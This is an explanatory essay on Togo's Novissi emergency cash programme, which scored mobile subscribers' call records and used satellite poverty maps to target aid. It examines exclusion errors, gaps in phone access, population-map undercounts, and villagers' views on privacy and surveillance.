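Satellites photograph a millet farmer's village in Niger, even though robot companies are unlikely to pay for film of her. If she makes a call on her nephew's phone, the phone company records the time and the mast that carried the call. She can appear in this kind of data without reading, going online or meeting a data collector. In 2020 the government of Togo, also in West Africa, used such records and images to decide who would receive emergency cash.

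### A cash programme designed in ten days

Togo imposed lockdowns soon after its first Covid-19 cases in March 2020, and many people who relied on each day's earnings could no longer work. On 8 April the government launched Novissi, which means "solidarity" in Ewe. Lawson, Koudeka and colleagues (2023) report in *Novissi Togo* that officials designed it in ten days. Cina Lawson was the minister in charge, so this is partly the government's own account. Applicants dialled a code on any mobile phone and typed in their voter number, and the programme paid them through mobile money, an account tied to a SIM card. At first it paid informal workers around the capital, Lomé. Women got about $22.50 a month and men $20. By August 2021 Novissi had paid out $34 million to more than 920,000 people, about a quarter of the country's adults.

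Paying only informal workers was a poor way to reach the neediest people in the countryside. Togo had no register of household incomes, and its last census, from 2011, had not recorded wealth. When the American charity GiveDirectly funded a rural expansion, the government used a method that Aiken, Bellue and colleagues designed and then evaluated in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

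To choose areas, the team used an existing map that estimates wealth for squares of land 2.4 kilometres across. Smythe and Blumenstock (2022) explain in *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* that researchers make such maps by training software to match satellite images with household surveys, then applying it to places without surveys. The surveys used for this map came from neighbouring countries. Aiken and colleagues averaged the wealth estimates within each of Togo's 397 cantons, giving more weight to squares with more people. The government then made the 100 poorest cantons eligible.

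Choosing people within those cantons took three steps:

1. **Records:** Togo's two phone companies supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile money for 5.83 million SIM cards. They showed who contacted whom, when and through which mast, but not what anyone said. Software turned each subscriber's records into as many as 1,042 measures, such as the number of contacts or the share of calls made at night.
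2. **Survey:** In September 2020 interviewers phoned people in the poor cantons and spent about 40 minutes asking about their households. This produced 8,915 usable interviews. A call was too short to itemise spending, so the team estimated each household's daily consumption from 12 facts about its possessions and members.
3. **Prediction:** A model learned which patterns of phone use went with low estimates. It then gave every subscriber a score, and the programme paid the applicants with the lowest ones.

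The scores correlated with the survey estimates at 0.41. Scores based only on the places people called from correlated at 0.35, so where subscribers lived accounted for much of the model's accuracy.

### A worked example of an exclusion error

An exclusion error is a poor person whom the programme wrongly turns down. The rate is:

exclusion error = poor people missed ÷ all poor people

The rural budget covered 29 per cent of applicants. In a group of 1,000 phone owners in the eligible cantons, that would be enough to pay 290 people, who should be the poorest 290. The phone model would select only 136 of them and miss 154, an exclusion error of 53 per cent (154 ÷ 290). The other 154 payments would go to people who are better off, though often not by much, since 76 per cent of those surveyed were living on less than $1.90 a day.

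The table compares this with other methods. Aiken and colleagues also simulated a national programme, using a survey from 2018 and 2019 in which interviewers visited homes and recorded actual consumption.

| Who gets the money first | Poorest people missed, rural programme | Poorest people missed, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| People chosen at random | 70% | 71% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
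| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| People with the lowest phone-based scores | 53% | 50% |
| People with the fewest possessions | 70% | 46% |
| People with the lowest consumption estimated from 12 household facts | not tested | 37% |

Compared with paying everyone in the poorest cantons, the phone model made 21 per cent fewer exclusion errors in the rural programme and 4 per cent fewer in the national simulation. It made 9 to 35 per cent more errors nationally than the methods in the last two rows, but those would have needed a register of every household, which Togo did not have. The 35 per cent figure probably overstates the advantage of the 12-fact estimate, because the team built and tested that estimate on the same survey, and such formulas become less accurate over time.

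The phone model was a modest improvement on what Togo could otherwise have done that autumn. In the worked example, it would find 23 more of the poorest 290 people than the prefecture method. A simple rule that put farm workers first did nearly as well as the model in the rural programme and slightly better nationally. The model also goes out of date quickly. When Aiken and colleagues tested it with a survey and phone records about 18 months old, it lost nearly as much accuracy as it had gained over geographic targeting.

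The rural figures also depend on what counts as "poor". The researchers trained the model on the estimate based on 12 household facts and judged it by the same estimate. Nationally, the estimate explains 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. A version built for rural households explained only 17 per cent, so the evaluation may have counted some correct choices as mistakes and some mistakes as correct.

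### People without a phone or a SIM of their own

These error rates exclude people without phones, who could not receive the money. In the 2018–2019 survey, 71 per cent of rural men owned a phone, compared with 33 per cent of rural women. The people missing from the phone records were also poorer on average. Households that gave interviewers no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

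Gaps this large do not show up in international averages. GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026* (2026), from the association of mobile operators, finds women in low- and middle-income countries 7 per cent less likely than men to own a mobile phone. In rural Togo, by the older survey, they were 54 per cent less likely. The gap in internet use is wider almost everywhere. Women are 12 per cent less likely than men to use mobile internet, and TechTrendsKE's *810 Million Women Still Offline as Mobile Gender Gap Persists, GSMA Warns* (2026) gives the gap in sub-Saharan Africa as 26 per cent. Novissi avoided this wider gap because it worked on the cheapest phones, but a smartphone assistant would face it.

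People without a phone could put their own SIM into somebody else's phone. But a SIM bought in order to apply has no history for the model to score, and 27 per cent of the SIMs that registered in the first two months had made no call and sent no text in the period the model covered. Sharing a SIM causes a different problem. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (Aiken, Thakur and Blumenstock, 2021) studies SIM sharing using Novissi's registrations, and Lawson and colleagues cite its estimate that 22 per cent of SIM cards are shared. If the farmer used her nephew's SIM in such a system, the model would combine her few short calls with his and score the two of them as one person who travels often and phones the city.

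Applicants also had to read, because the registration menu was text and the programme sent rejections by text message. Only 72 per cent of those who tried to register succeeded, and a successful registration took four attempts on average. Some people no doubt had a relative or neighbour read for them, but Aiken and colleagues do not report how many could not read.

These hurdles excluded more people than the model did. About 40 per cent of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register. If the poorest voters tried and succeeded at the same rates as everyone else, and the model identified 61 per cent of those who registered (its rate among successful registrants), the programme would have paid about 18 in every 100 of the poorest voters.

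Aiken and colleagues found no sign that the model wrongly turned down women more often than men. However, they checked this among heads of household with active phone numbers, and most of the inequality arises earlier, in who belongs to that group. Women made up 63 per cent of recipients across the whole programme, but more than half of all recipients came from its first phase, around Lomé, which did not use the phone-based scores.

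### Villages on population maps

The step that chose cantons could miss people even though satellites can photograph everyone's roof, because it also needed a map of where people live. Such maps can be badly wrong in the countryside. Their makers usually take a census total for a large area and divide it among small squares according to the buildings and other signs of settlement in satellite images.

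Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, tested five widely used population maps against resettlement figures from 307 dam projects in 35 countries. They compared the reported number of people who had to move for each reservoir with the number each map placed inside the flooded area. All five maps were too low, by 53 to 84 per cent. Accuracy improved over time, but according to Down To Earth's *Rural communities undercounted in global data by up to 84%, study warns*, the maps for 2010 still missed 32 to 77 per cent of the residents.

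The researchers concluded that even the best map underestimates the rural population by half. Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted?*, object that an undercount this large would leave between 1 and 2.6 billion people out of the world total. Families sometimes left long before the dam was finished, so a map made ten years before completion could correctly show an empty valley. At one German dam only about 13 people had to move, so an error of five or six people is large as a percentage. In the sample for 2000, 203 of the 307 areas were in China. Without them, one map's error shrinks from 67 to 12 per cent and another's grows from 53 to 71. Most importantly, Koebe and colleagues argue that the maps often place villagers in the nearest town, where they are still counted in the total.

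The original team has since accepted part of this, writing in a note on Aalto University's *Significant proportion of world's rural population missing from global estimates, says study* that people mapped in the wrong place may still have been counted. WorldPop's *Global population data experts refute claims of systematic rural underrepresentation* defends current maps as much better than the old ones, though WorldPop makes one of the five maps. There is fairly strong evidence that older maps put rural people in the wrong places, but data from the dams cannot show that censuses missed half of them.

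A population map that puts people in the wrong places can by itself change which cantons get aid. Suppose a canton's town scores 60 for wealth and its villages score 20, with half the people in the town and half in the villages. The canton's average is 40. If the map puts three-quarters of the people in the town, the average rises to 50, and the canton could drop off the list of the poorest 100. Nobody knows whether this happened in Togo, because Novissi used a more detailed population map that the dam study did not test.

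### What a call record contains

Call records show when a SIM was in use, roughly where, and which numbers it called or sent money to. Satellite images show roofs, roads and fields. Neither shows what people believe or why, whereas the radio monitors in Uganda at least passed on complaints in people's own words.

If the farmer had a SIM and phoned her sister to ask for seed, the phone record would show a four-minute call and perhaps a small transfer the next day. A satellite might show her field turning green three weeks late. A model could link both patterns to poverty if they often occur together, and a programme could then pay her without anyone needing to understand Zarma. The data would not show why she sowed late, or whether she thinks her sister owed her the seed.

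Phone records can reveal habits connected with belief. Someone who never calls during Muslim prayer times or church services may be praying, but she may also be asleep or out of credit. The gap in her calls doesn't indicate what she believes or what she prays for.

### What subscribers agreed to

Aiken and colleagues obtained consent from the people in the phone survey before linking their answers to their call records. They do not describe asking the other subscribers, although the model scored all of them. The phone companies supplied the records for the programme. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and kept the data on secure servers under a plan approved by a committee at the University of California, Berkeley. They acknowledge that the codes do not make everyone anonymous. Someone who knows that the farmer phoned from her village on Monday and from a hospital in the capital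 on Thursday might be able to pick out the one SIM with matching records.

Rural subscribers could have given informed consent only if they understood what phone companies record. In *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024) first tried to discuss call records with people in Togo by phone. Many did not know what the companies recorded, and some thought they kept the content of calls. The team then made laminated picture cards showing calls, texts, location and mobile money, and took them to villages. In early 2023 they interviewed 32 people about privacy. None had gone beyond middle school, and nine had never been to school. Fifteen used the cards to discuss phone records. People picked up the cards and rearranged them as they talked, which suggests that collectors can explain such data to someone who does not read.

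Most worries were about people nearby. Of the 32, 14 mentioned shame and nine mentioned jealousy. One woman had gone three days without food for her family and told only her brother-in-law. Another hides her profits because her husband would drink them. Of the 15 who discussed phone records, 11 worried mainly about spouses, relatives or neighbours seeing the records. They worried far less about the government, which several described as too distant to envy them or gossip about them. Some hoped the government would use the records to find and help the poor. Four were pleased that the records existed, because they could settle arguments over whether someone had sent money.

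The exception was a 60-year-old man who said that someone with a phone "has nowhere to hide". He compared the phone to a father whose orders he had to follow.

Thirteen people also heard four short stories about how the government might use phone records. All 13 supported using the records to give money to the poor and opposed using them to force poor people to work or to punish those who did not practise a religion. Ten doubted that the records were accurate. One woman pointed out that the money in someone's account may belong to somebody else, a problem similar to that of shared SIMs.

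These interviews are good evidence of which harms villagers think of first, but weaker evidence that they trust the state. Many participants initially thought the researchers worked for Novissi, and village officials helped recruit them. The same family has governed Togo since 1967, so people may also have been careful about criticising the government to strangers.

The findings complicate the case for community control. Five tribes can reasonably look after Māori recordings, but many of these villagers would fear a village elder who held everyone's mobile money records. Kahn and colleagues suggest combining local control with strict limits on who in the community may see the data, and fixed dates after which nobody may keep or use it.

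### Emergency aid and the risk of surveillance

In the autumn of 2020, the aid was large and urgently needed. A budget of $4 million for about 60,000 people was roughly $67 each, or eight weeks' living costs for someone on $1.18 a day. Building a household register would have taken many months and sent interviewers door to door during an epidemic. But phone records can also show who was near a protest and whom they called afterwards, and a government that has obtained them for aid may find it easier to ask for them again.

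Novissi could have reduced this danger and still used the phone model. Training the model required only the records of people who had answered the survey and agreed. Everyone else had to apply, so the program could have used a recorded message in Ewe or Kabyè to ask applicants for permission before scoring them. Millions of other subscribers would then have gone unscored, though applicants would have waited longer for an answer. This would not have protected everyone, because an applicant's records also include the people she called.

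The argument from urgency weakens once the emergency is over. In 2021 the World Bank's *Prioritizing the Poorest and Most Vulnerable in West Africa* announced that Novissi's platform would become part of a national safety net, and Togo planned a household register and a unique identity number for each person. A later World Bank document describes a programme called ASTRE, with regular payments for the chronically poor, extra payments after conflict or climate shocks, and a system for government bodies to exchange data. A good register should find more of the poor than call records do, so the government would have less reason to use those records. But the data exchange makes it easier to use information collected for aid for other purposes, so it needs legal limits before the next emergency.

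Other countries have tried similar methods. *Scaling Up Social Assistance Where Data is Scarce*, a World Bank review, covers pandemic programmes in Togo, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and a later programme in Lomé. *Poverty Mapping*, a July 2026 review, reports that aid decisions increasingly draw on phone data. Its examples include a feasibility study in Afghanistan that tested how well phone records could separate the very poorest households from others. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, phone records scored 0.68, a list of possessions 0.73 and measured consumption 0.71. Phone records were nearly as accurate as a household survey there too, but only for households that had a phone.
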